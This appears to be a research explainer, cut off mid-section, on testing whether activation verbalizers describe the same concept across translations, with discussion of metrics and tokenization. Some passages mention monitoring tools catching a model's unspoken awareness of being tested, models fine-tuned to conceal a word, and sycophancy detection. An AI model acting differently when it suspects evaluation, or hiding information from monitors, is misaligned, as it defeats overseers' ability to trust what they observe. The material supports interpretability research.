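# Using translations to test whether activation verbalizers decode the same concept in every language

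## What an activation verbalizer does and why translations can test it

An activation verbalizer is a tool that describes in ordinary words what a language model represents at one point in its computation. It takes a list of numbers copied from inside the model and returns text, such as "a passage about stormy weather". Researchers want such tools because people can't interpret the raw numbers by looking at them, and because a model's internal computation can contain things that never appear in its answer. Most verbalizers are language models themselves, and their descriptions are sometimes wrong. One way to look for errors is to give the examined model the same content in several languages and compare the verbalizer's descriptions. Most of the direct evidence about this idea comes from experiments on translating single words. No one seems to have published a systematic test of a trained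 verbalizer on translated inputs.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Call the model under examination the subject model. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out in an introduction for non-experts. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to what was there before. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the step as

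$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where *i* is the position of the token, *j* is the layer and *f* stands for whatever that layer computes. The vector *h* at one position after one layer is a hidden state, also known as an activation. The hidden states at one position, followed from layer to layer, make up the residual stream.

In the formula, the list of hidden states inside the brackets stops at position *i*, so the hidden state at that position cannot depend on later tokens. This matters for translated inputs because when a word spans several tokens, only the states at its last token or later can reflect the whole word.

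The choice of layer also matters. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on a readout called the Jacobian lens, the first layer's residual stream contains hardly any information beyond which token the model has just received. After the last layer, the model uses a fixed matrix called the unembedding to turn the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. So "cloud" and its French equivalent "nuage" are just different tokens at the first layer, and by the last layer the residual stream mostly concerns the next token. If the model has a concept common to both words, it should appear somewhere in between.

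### Three simpler ways to examine a hidden state

With the logit lens, a researcher multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which the model normally applies only after the last layer, and looks at which tokens score highest. Lincroft and colleagues give an example in which the layer-20 state at the word "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. They also warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list.

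Activation patching changes a model's hidden states, whereas the logit lens only reads them. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves a hidden state. They then run the model on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and replace the hidden state at a chosen layer and position with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" to "Paris", the saved state was enough to produce the source answer in that context. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else.

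A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one known property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. To build one for language, a researcher would collect hidden states from French and German texts, label them, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea for studying the layers of neural networks and found that classes became easier to separate with a straight boundary at deeper layers. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews the standing objection that the method is correlational. An accurate probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model depends on it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

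### What goes into a verbalizer and what comes out

A probe scores a property chosen in advance, and the logit lens returns individual tokens. A verbalizer returns sentences about anything the hidden state it is given might contain. Some verbalizers also take a question. In an example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the verbalizer receives three vectors from layer 18, taken while the subject model processed a film review, followed by the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"

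Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, divide the field into methods that need no training and methods that do. The main kinds, with one close relative, are these:

- Patchscopes, and the similar SelfIE, patch a hidden state into a separate prompt that makes an unmodified model put the content into words.
- Activation oracles, which grew out of an earlier method called LatentQA, are language models trained to answer questions about hidden states.
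- Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) train a verbalizer together with a second model that must rebuild the hidden state from the verbalizer's text.
- The Jacobian lens, the relative, returns a ranked list of the tokens that a hidden state disposes the model to produce, on average across contexts.

In most of these, the verbalizer is the subject model itself or a modified copy of it. This is convenient but not necessary, since *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one shared decoder to explain the activations of several models.

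Some methods are much more accurate than others. Zhao and colleagues took hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of short texts and scored, from 0 to 1, how well each method's answers matched the text. At its best layer, Patchscopes scored 0.027 and SelfIE 0.120, compared with 0.423 for an activation oracle and 0.475 for LatentQA. Zhao and colleagues had a stake in the comparison because it included their own method, which scored higher than all four. Every text was in English, so the scores don't measure how well the methods work in other languages.

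### The missing answer key

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways a verbalizer can fail, using a source sentence that says Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2002. The verbalizer can produce "an award ceremony was held", which is true but omits nearly all the detail. It can also confabulate, producing a fluent sentence with the wrong host or date. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including a poor fit between the hidden state and the verbalizer, too little training data, and the verbalizer's bias toward what text usually contains.

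A reader can catch both errors here by checking the source sentence, but much of what a verbalizer produces can't be checked this way. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes truths about the input, truths determined by the hidden state itself, and truths about the whole process, such as what the model plans. Only claims about the input can be checked directly, but people who monitor models care most about plans and intentions.

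In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's descriptions already mentioned a rabbit, and the model later rhymed with "rabbit". The first line contains a carrot but no rabbit, so comparing the description with the input would have marked the claim as an invention. The researchers needed a separate experiment to support it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description (with matching changes to the other rhyme words), converted the difference back into a vector and added it to the hidden state. This redirected the rhyme in about half the attempts.

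A verbalizer's failure to name a concept is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activation from whether an oracle can name it. An oracle may output a near synonym, or give the right word a fair probability without ever producing it.

A good training score also doesn't guarantee that each claim in a description is true. An NLA learns from how well the second model rebuilds the hidden state, and Denamganaï used that second model to score descriptions from one released NLA. It ranked the true description above descriptions of unrelated activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent descriptions with one false claim, it scored the true one higher only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sample was small (35 cases), and "true" meant the NLA's own explanation, which the test assumed to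 be correct. Still, a description can evidently identify its activation while its individual claims remain in doubt.

### Choosing inputs so that the right answer is predictable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack ground truth" and work around this by changing the input. They examined whether NLAs detect a model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested. Nobody can observe that recognition directly, but researchers can construct conversations in which it should be stronger or weaker. The NLA's descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluation transcripts than on real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. In one set of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

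This is counterfactual reasoning about what a correct report would have been if the input had differed in this one respect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies it to behaviour. The researchers edit an input, observe how the subject model's behaviour changes, and use the observed result as the ground truth when they judge whether tools such as activation oracles help someone predict the change. In a translation test, the prediction comes from the meaning of the words, and there is no such observed result to use as ground truth.

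Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how to choose what a patch changes. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" is in English, concerns a particular landmark, and is about a location. Patching from an Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro", changes the language and may leave factual recall unchanged. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the language. They use patching to locate the parts of a model that perform a task, but the same two changes can also test a verbalizer. Its report about the landmark should change when the landmark does, but not when only the language does.

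To run the test with single words, the researcher gives the subject model "cloud", the French "nuage" and the German "Wolke" in turn, and passes the hidden state at each word's last token to the verbalizer. All three descriptions should name the same concept, CLOUD. The researcher then repeats the process with "lemon" as the contrast input, and the description should now name LEMON. A verbalizer that produces "cloud" for the English word and "a French noun" for "nuage" has failed to name the same concept in both languages, even though its description of "nuage" is true.

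Without the lemon, a verbalizer could pass by returning the same empty phrase for everything. Denamganaï observes that every activation has vacuous true descriptions, such as "the model is processing text", and that a scoring rule which accepts any true description rewards these too. Matching reports for "cloud", "nuage" and "Wolke" are therefore evidence of decoding only if the report also changes when the concept does.

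### What the test takes for granted

The prediction that three reports should match rests on two assumptions. One is that the translations mean the same thing. This is nearly true of concrete nouns, but English "cloud" also refers to remote computing, for which German speakers normally use the English loanword rather than "Wolke". A concept can also have several good names in one language. Dumas and colleagues list "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" as valid French words for SHOP. They also mention "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no single-word English counterpart.

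The other assumption is that the subject model represents the shared meaning. Even when two words are perfect translations, a model, perhaps one trained on little German, can represent them differently. A verbalizer that returned different descriptions would then be working correctly. In the simplest version of a shared representation that Dumas and colleagues consider, the hidden state for a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part, $z_C + z_\ell$, and each part can change independently. The test requires only that each language's hidden state contain the concept in some form the verbalizer could be expected to recognise. Their experiments support a shared representation for very simple concepts, but they caution that more complex ones might behave differently.

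### Three languages that can change separately

"Changing the language" is ambiguous because a translation test involves up to three languages: the surface language, in which the subject model's input is written; the language the subject model is about to write in; and the language of the verbalizer's description.

In ordinary text the input and output languages usually match, since a model that has just processed French will most likely continue in French. Replacing an English passage with a French one therefore changes both. With the translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues, researchers can vary either language while keeping the other fixed. One such prompt lists a few English words with their French equivalents and ends with "cloud" and a blank for the French word. The word to translate is English, and the next word should be "nuage".

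Hidden states carry information about the language the model will reply in. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. So a description that mentions Russian when the input is English isn't necessarily an error.

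Verbalizers most often write in English. The English word "cloud" in a description of "nuage" is therefore weak evidence that the subject model held the concept in English, since a verbalizer trained to write English would produce an English word either way. For NLAs, there is some evidence that the English wording is not essential. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated finished descriptions into French, the second model rebuilt the hidden states only slightly less well. Because they translated the text after the verbalizer had written it, the experiment does not show whether a verbalizer working in French would produce equally good descriptions.

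## Building the translation sets and scoring agreement

A translation test needs a list of concepts, inputs that express each one in several languages, contrast inputs, and a rule for deciding whether two descriptions match. Any of these choices can raise or lower the measured agreement even if the verbalizer stays the same. The closest precedents are word-translation experiments on language models and evaluations of verbalizers in a single language.

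### Choosing concepts and translations

Concrete nouns are the easiest place to start. Dumas and colleagues took 200 picturable words, such as "ant" and "apple", from the Basic English word list. They looked up each word in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary organised by concept, and used the first concept listed for it.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are one token long and have a one-token English translation. They used the translation service DeepL to translate these words into German, French and Russian. They translated each word both alone and in a sentence, where context could show which meaning was intended, and dropped the word if the two translations didn't match.

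Starting from single tokens simplifies measurement but limits which words can be used. Tokenizers tend to keep frequent words whole, so the list favours common ones. The restriction also works poorly in other languages. In Llama 2, only 45 of the 104 German words and 15 of the 115 Russian words were single tokens. In a separate check on Estonian, only one of 99 words was, so a test that required single tokens would include almost no Estonian.

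DeepL supplied one translation per word, while BabelNet lists many words for the same concept. The longer list helps most with scoring. If the French answer key for SHOP contains only "magasin", a verbalizer's correct answer of "boutique" counts as an error. A long list can cause problems for inputs, because some of the words may have other meanings. Dumas and colleagues give "Katze" and "Kater" as German words for CAT, but "Kater", a tomcat, is also the ordinary German word for a hangover. A verbalizer that returns "hangover" for "Kater" without context may be decoding the hidden state correctly. It seems sensible to accept every valid word in the output but use only unambiguous words as inputs.

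### Shared spellings and words that don't match one to one

Wendler and colleagues removed words that share a first token across languages, such as the English "photograph" and the French "photographier", which both begin with "photo". They wanted to know which language the model's intermediate states favoured, and a shared token can't be attributed to one language. Dumas and colleagues likewise rejected any pair of different concepts whose words shared a first token.

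Shared tokens cause a different problem in a verbalizer test. The model begins its computation for both words from the same vector, so a verbalizer could produce the same description by recovering the spelling, without any concept common to the two languages. The German "Computer" is an extreme case because it is spelled the same as the English word. Removing overlapping words fixes this but can leave far fewer words in some languages than in others. After Wendler and colleagues filtered out shared prefixes and failed translations, they had 139 Chinese words but only 56 French ones. If a researcher compares French with Chinese using all the words left in each, a difference in agreement could come from the words rather than the languages. The comparison should use only concepts that remain in every language after filtering.

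A researcher could score cognates as a separate group instead of discarding them. If agreement is much higher for cognates than for pairs like "cloud" and "nuage", similar spelling probably explains some of it. A language in another script is a useful further check, since Russian "облако" shares no letters with "cloud".

Languages can also divide meanings differently. Russian "рука" covers both the hand and the arm, which are separate words in the Basic English list. Suppose the researcher enters "рука" as the Russian for HAND and the verbalizer produces "arm". The description is correct for the Russian word, but it would be wrong under a one-to-one answer key. Worse, if ARM is also in the set, "рука" and "arm" would count as different concepts, so a correct match would look like a false one.

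Translating each word back into the original language catches many of these cases. For example, "рука" comes back as both "hand" and "arm". The researcher can then drop the concept, merge HAND and ARM into one entry, or put the word in a sentence that makes the meaning clear. Merging keeps the most data, but the test can no longer detect whether the verbalizer distinguishes the two.

### Single words or whole sentences

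Single words are useful because the expected answer is short and predictable. But they are unusual inputs, since language models and most verbalizers train on running text, and a lone noun gives the model little context. A neutral carrier sentence, such as "The next word is cloud", is a compromise. The rest of the sentence must not hint at the answer. If it mentions rain and a grey sky, a verbalizer could produce "cloud" from those words alone.

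For longer inputs, researchers can use parallel texts, which are the same passages in many languages. One example is FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into about 200 languages. *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, not peer reviewed) used 1,000 FLORES-200 sentences in six languages to look for components of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states that are specific to one language. Another is MMMLU, a professional translation of 14,042 exam questions into 14 languages, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) used to study language bias in models that grade other models' answers.

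Sentences are closer to what people want to monitor, but their descriptions are harder to compare. If a sentence says that a storm closed a port, the verbalizer might describe the English version as "severe weather" and the French version as "disruption to shipping". Both descriptions are true, but they don't match. An activation oracle takes questions, so the researcher can ask about the same detail in both languages ("What caused the closure?"). An NLA doesn't take questions, so a fairer comparison would be to collect several descriptions of each version and check which facts from the sentence appear in them.

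It is also less obvious which token to decode, because word order differs between languages. The tenth token in English and the tenth in Japanese usually don't correspond. Zwirner and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the median strength of each component across all the tokens in a sentence. That works for a numerical measure, but a verbalizer is trained on real hidden states, and a median of many states might not resemble any of them.

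### Reading comparable positions

The same problem arises inside words. Llama 2 splits "nuage" into pieces, starting with "nu", which is French for "naked". A hidden state taken at that piece can't reflect the rest of the word. The word's last token is the natural place to read, and there is good evidence that models assemble words there.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the hidden state at the last token of a multi-token English word is enough to recover the whole word. They put that state in place of the X in a Patchscopes prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", and checked whether the model wrote out the word. With states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2 7B, it did so for 64% of words. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) also gives evidence that last-token positions lose information about the individual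 tokens in early layers, as one would expect if the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the word.

However, 22.6% of the multi-token words in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues were not decoded correctly from any layer. For some of them, the model may not build a whole-word representation. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, show that the way a word is split can greatly affect how the model processes it. They took English words that have their own token in Llama 2 7B, forced the model to process them in pieces, and compared the result with the intact word. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" barely changed the model's next-token predictions, but splitting it into "advance" and "d" led to predictions such as "raft", apparently because the model treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

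Both experiments used only English, but they suggest that a translation test could go wrong for reasons unrelated to the verbalizer or to meaning. If the tokenizer keeps "cloud" whole and splits the Estonian word badly, the Estonian hidden state may lack the concept. A researcher can check for this by artificially splitting the English word too. If splitting "cloud" lowers agreement about as much as translating it into Estonian does, the splitting is a likely cause. Reporting agreement separately by number of tokens would also help.

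The activation should come from a layer after the model has assembled the word. Across twelve models, Busigin and Pinter found that assembly is concentrated in an early stretch of layers that ends between 6% and 30% of the way through, depending on the model. Kaplan and colleagues found that a few words took up to 15 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. Trained verbalizers usually read later than this. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly read about two-thirds of the way through the model, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports its best single-layer results at 62%. By then the state may be shifting toward predicting the next token. In the repetition experiment, success peaked by layer 7 and then declined. A late reading at "nuage" could therefore describe what is likely to follow the word in French, which may differ from what follows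 "cloud" in English.

Reading several positions reduces the risk of missing the concept. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve models, each fine-tuned to conceal one of the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The explanations stated the hidden word at only 14% to 27% of positions, so reading one random position would usually have missed it. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle why a model was about to revise its reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it read only the last activation and 2.10 when it read the last 50.

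Using more positions per sentence makes the comparison unfair when translations differ in length. Suppose each position has an independent 20% chance of yielding the concept, and the researcher counts a success if any position does. A five-token sentence then succeeds 67% of the time and its eight-token translation 83%, even though the verbalizer is equally good at both. The researcher should fix the number of positions, and the rule for choosing them, before looking at any descriptions.

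### Contrast inputs

A contrast input for the English "cloud" can be a word for a different concept, either in the same language, such as "lemon", or in another language, such as the French "citron". The two contrasts detect different failures. If a verbalizer describes both "nuage" and "citron" as "a French noun", its descriptions will match within French but not between French and English. If it describes every word as "a common noun", its descriptions will match both within and between languages.

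The third comparison is with a paraphrase in the same language. "Shop" and "store" have roughly the same meaning but different tokens, associations and frequencies. If descriptions of "shop" and "store" match no more often than descriptions of "shop" and "magasin", the change of language probably isn't the main source of disagreement. Without the paraphrase, a researcher might attribute a drop in agreement to the switch to French when any change of wording would have caused it.

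Very different concepts are easy to tell apart. A verbalizer that can only tell weather from fruit will separate CLOUD from LEMON perfectly. Separating CLOUD from FOG is harder, because "something to do with weather" fits both. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims in NLA explanations against the input text, claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details. An NLA could plausibly do well on distant contrasts and badly on close ones, so researchers should score the two separately.

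Evaluations of verbalizers already use similar ideas. Bauer and colleagues describe a "swap test", which checks whether an oracle's answer changes when it receives activations from a meaningfully different context. Their evaluation suite, AObench, includes a stricter version in which the tokens are identical and only the earlier context differs. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a fixed list of candidate concepts and swaps the hidden state to see whether the ranking of candidates changes. A fixed list would suit a translation test because the candidates stay the same whichever language the hidden state came from.

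### Four agreement rates and a corrected score

Each pair of readings scores 1 if the two descriptions name the same concept and 0 if they don't. Uninformative answers such as "a French noun" must be scored like any other, because leaving them out would hide the failures that the contrasts should reveal. Averaging the scores over many pairs gives four rates.

| Rate | What the two readings have in common | Example |
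|---|---|---|
| $A_{rep}$ | The same hidden state, read twice | "cloud" and the same "cloud" |
| $A_{same}$ | The same concept in different languages | "cloud" and "nuage" |
| $A_{diff}$ | Neither concept nor language | "cloud" and "citron" |
| $A_{lang}$ | The same language but different concepts | "nuage" and "citron" |

$A_{rep}$ is needed because a verbalizer doesn't always give the same answer twice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample NLA explanations at a temperature of 1, so chance affects each word choice. If a verbalizer's repeated descriptions agree only 80% of the time, we shouldn't expect 95% agreement after the language changes. $A_{diff}$ sets the floor, since some descriptions match even when the concepts are unrelated. It is easy to measure. With 100 concepts in two languages, the researcher can pair each English description with the 99 French descriptions of other concepts.

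These rates suggest a corrected score:

$$A_{corr} = \frac{A_{same} - A_{diff}}{A_{rep} - A_{diff}}$$

This score is a proposal, not an established measure. It equals 0 when translations match no more often than unrelated words, and 1 when changing the language reduces agreement no more than the verbalizer's usual inconsistency does. Its form is adapted from standard measures of agreement between raters. As *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and several related measures all subtract the agreement expected by chance, then divide by the largest possible excess over chance. Their maximum is perfect agreement, 1, which the proposed score replaces with $A_{rep}$.

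There is a simple reason why $A_{rep}$ works as a maximum. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the verbalizer gives answer *k* for the English state, and $q_k$ the probability for the French one. Two English readings match with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two French readings with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and an English and a French reading with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. Because $(p_k - q_k)^2$ is never negative,

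$$\sum_k p_k q_k \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right)$$

So if $A_{rep}$ is the average over both languages, $A_{same}$ can exceed it only through sampling error. The argument requires separate random readings. If the researcher switches the randomness off, every repeat is identical, so $A_{rep}$ is always 1 and the score no longer accounts for an unstable verbalizer.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A verbalizer reads hidden states for a set of English and French nouns. Repeated readings match 80% of the time, translations 59% and unrelated words 10%. The corrected agreement is

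$$\frac{0.59 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = \frac{0.49}{0.70} = 0.70$$

Changing the language removes about 30% of the above-chance agreement. If paraphrases within English match 66% of the time, using 0.66 in place of 0.80 raises the score to about 0.88, so most of the loss would come from rewording rather than from the change of language. If $A_{lang}$ were 0.30, three times $A_{diff}$, the descriptions would evidently contain a good deal of information about the language itself.

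For the verbalizer that always returns "a common noun", translations match 100% of the time, but $A_{rep}$ and $A_{diff}$ are also 1, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. An undefined score is correct here, because the test gives no information about the concepts. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating AI-generated answers, notes that raw agreement does not account for chance agreement, which is high when one label dominates.

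A verbalizer that almost always gives the empty answer is a bigger problem, because the formula still returns a number. Suppose $A_{rep}$ is 0.93, $A_{same}$ is 0.92 and $A_{diff}$ is 0.90. The corrected score is 0.67, but if $A_{same}$ falls by one percentage point, the score drops to 0.33. Researchers should publish the separate rates along with the ratio and ignore the ratio when the denominator is small.

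The number of concepts also limits precision. One experiment by Dumas and colleagues used 200 pairs of prompts, but these came from only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. For a rate of 0.59, 200 independent pairs would give a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If pairs that share a source concept always give the same result, the effective sample is closer to 41 and the margin is about 15 points. To account for this in the error bars, a researcher can resample whole concepts instead of individual pairs.

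### Accuracy in each language

Agreement alone doesn't show whether the descriptions are right. Suppose a verbalizer names the correct concept for 90% of English words and 60% of German words, and its errors in the two languages are independent. Both descriptions would be right for only 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of translation pairs. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the figure would only rise to 60%, the German accuracy. Low agreement can therefore result simply from the verbalizer being worse at German.

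The reverse also happens, since accurate raters agree often without having anything else in common. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the rate at which two independent observers with accuracies *m* and *p* are either both right or both wrong:

$$mp + (1-m)(1-p)$$

At 95% accuracy each, this is 0.905. For the English and German verbalizer it is 0.58 rather than 0.54 because it also counts cases where both descriptions are wrong. In a test with many possible concepts, two wrong descriptions usually won't name the same one, so 0.54 is the better estimate of $A_{same}$.

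Corrected agreement is not a substitute for accuracy. If errors are random, with a 90% chance of a correct description at each reading of any English word and a 60% chance for any German word, and wrong answers never match, then repeated readings match 81% of the time in English and 36% in German, which averages to 58.5%. With $A_{same}$ at 54% and $A_{diff}$ at 0, the corrected agreement is 0.92, even though the verbalizer gets 40% of its German readings wrong. If it instead makes the same mistakes about the same words every time, $A_{rep}$ is 1 and the score is 0.54. The corrected score can therefore separate unstable errors from persistent ones, but only accuracy measures how many errors there are.

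Research on language models as graders has run into the same issue. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured the accuracy of a model's verdicts and their consistency across languages, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The basic grader was 74.5% accurate on a dataset of story endings, with a kappa of only 0.24. On a set of exam questions, its accuracy was 56.2% and its kappa was 0.55, so choosing by consistency alone would have favoured the setting with more mistakes.

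For concrete nouns, accuracy is easy to measure because the researcher chose the concept. It should appear separately for each language, next to the agreement rates. Where the correct answer isn't known, as with a model's plans, agreement may be the only measure available.

### How much scores move for other reasons

Some of the variation in a verbalizer's results comes from how researchers ask questions and score answers. Bauer and colleagues found a large example while building AObench. On a task about detecting sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, an activation oracle answered yes-or-no questions with an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. The oracles tended to answer "No" whatever the question, but they still gave "Yes" relatively more weight when it was correct. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than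 a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In a translation test, an oracle that answers "No" to "Is this about a cloud?" in every language would score perfect agreement, just like the verbalizer that always returns "a common noun". Comparing the weights the oracle puts on "Yes" and "No" avoids this problem. The researcher should compute AUC within each language first, because the oracle's bias toward "No" could be stronger in some languages than in others.

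Open-ended answers vary from one sample to the next, and Bauer and colleagues used this to filter out errors. They asked an oracle to identify a secret word that a model had learned to avoid. Without filtering, its answers were right 46.6% of the time. They sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least 80% of the answers agreed. Accuracy on those items was 94.3%, but they made up only 19.4% of the total.

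Such a filter could make the results of a translation test look much better than they should. If it kept most of the English items but few of the German ones, the measured agreement would reflect only the easiest German words. A researcher who uses a filter should apply it to each language separately, without using the translations to decide what to keep, and report the share of items kept. It would also be wise to report the agreement without filtering.

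The wording of the question also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their NLA verbalizers further, to answer questions as activation oracles do, and found that simple rewordings shifted evaluation scores by ±10%. One task compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The finding doesn't apply to ordinary NLA explanations, which involve no question. For oracles, though, rewording the question can shift scores by as much as a gap of a few points between French and German. The researcher should use the same English question with every hidden state, because translating the question along with the input would change two things at once, and should repeat the test with several versions of the question.

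### Deciding whether two descriptions match

The simplest scorer checks whether a description contains an accepted word for the concept. It is transparent and takes little compute. For the concept "cloud", however, it would miss "a white mass of water droplets in the sky" and could wrongly count a description of a software company that contains the word "cloud".

Embedding similarity handles different wordings better. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. Dumas and colleagues had a model write definitions from patched hidden states, then used a multilingual embedding model to compare each definition with the average of the BabelNet definitions for the same concept. They also measured its similarity to the definitions of other concepts, because a similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own. In the corrected score, similarities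 can replace the ones and zeros, with the similarity between unrelated concepts as $A_{diff}$.

Embedding similarity may barely separate descriptions of "hand" and "arm" because their meanings are so close. A multilingual embedding model might also give two French texts a higher similarity score simply because both are in French. This would raise $A_{lang}$ and lower $A_{same}$ even if every description were accurate. Keeping all the descriptions in English removes most of this language bias. If the verbalizer writes in other languages, the researcher can measure the bias by embedding known translations of the same definition.

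Retrieval tests whether the right hidden state can be picked out of a large set using its description. This is a poor substitute for checking which concept the description names. Denamganaï cites a decoder by Chalnev whose explanations identified the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

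Many researchers would use a language model as the judge. It can recognise that "the white mass of water droplets" describes a cloud, but its verdicts may depend on the language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) gave judge models the same material in different languages and treated each language's verdicts as if they came from a separate rater. Agreement between languages was low, with an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3, according to the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). If such a judge compared French descriptions with French definitions and German descriptions with German definitions, its own inconsistency could be mistaken for the verbalizer's.

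English descriptions also avoid much of this, provided the judge doesn't see the original input. A judge that knows the input was "nuage" might accept a vague description. It is safer to show the judge only the description and a fixed list of candidate concepts, including close ones such as FOG, and ask which fits best. The list should include "none of these", so that the judge doesn't have to assign a description like "a common noun" to a concept at random.

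Model judges need checking even in one language. Bauer and colleagues found it hard to get a model to correctly label an oracle's answers as good or bad, even with explicit criteria. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a narrower task, deciding whether an NLA explanation referred to the model being tested. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. A translation test would need a hand-graded sample like this for each language. Spread over six languages, 186 explanations would leave 31 per language, too few to distinguish a 3% error rate in German from a 10% one.

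## Whether models hold concepts in English or in a form shared by all languages

A translation test assumes that "cloud" and "nuage" lead the subject model to the same internal concept. There is a good deal of evidence that large models share something between languages, but researchers disagree about what it is. Some believe in an English pivot, where a model trained mostly on English converts other languages into English in its middle layers and converts the result back at the end. Others believe that the middle layers hold concepts belonging to no particular language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) explains that supporters of this shared concept space attribute the apparent use of English to a bias in the space, whose concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

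Whether a model holds concepts in English or in a form shared by all languages, "cloud" and "nuage" should have something in common for a verbalizer to find. But if the model converts concepts into English, a distinction that English lacks could disappear before the verbalizer reads the hidden state. If languages instead have largely separate representations, the verbalizer's descriptions of the two words could differ and both be right.

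### The English detour in Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues began their 2024 study with a news article's claim that a language model "thinks in English" and translates into Estonian at the last moment. They tested this claim on the three sizes of Llama 2. English made up 89.7% of the models' training text. Chinese made up only 0.13%, but this was still 2.6 billion tokens.

The researchers gave the models three tasks, each with one obvious next word. In the translation task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese equivalents, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), with a blank for the Chinese. In the repetition task, the model copied a word. In the cloze task, it filled a gap in a sentence, such as one about something people use to play soccer and basketball. They applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt at every layer and recorded the probability of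 the correct word and of its English equivalent.

For "fleur", the most probable word in the middle layers was "flower", even though the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word "花" became the most probable only near the end. The translation and cloze tasks showed the same pattern in all three model sizes. Neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and declined, and the Chinese word became more probable in the last five layers. Results were similar for German, French and Russian, and for Mistral-7B, which is from another company. Even in Estonian, which Llama-2-7B translated much less successfully, the English word came first in the translation task.

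It would be natural to conclude that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then into "花". Wendler and colleagues resist this conclusion because the logit lens is sensitive to only part of a hidden state. The unembedding matrix turns some directions in the state into token scores and largely ignores others. To estimate how much of a state *h* affects the next token, they define its token energy:

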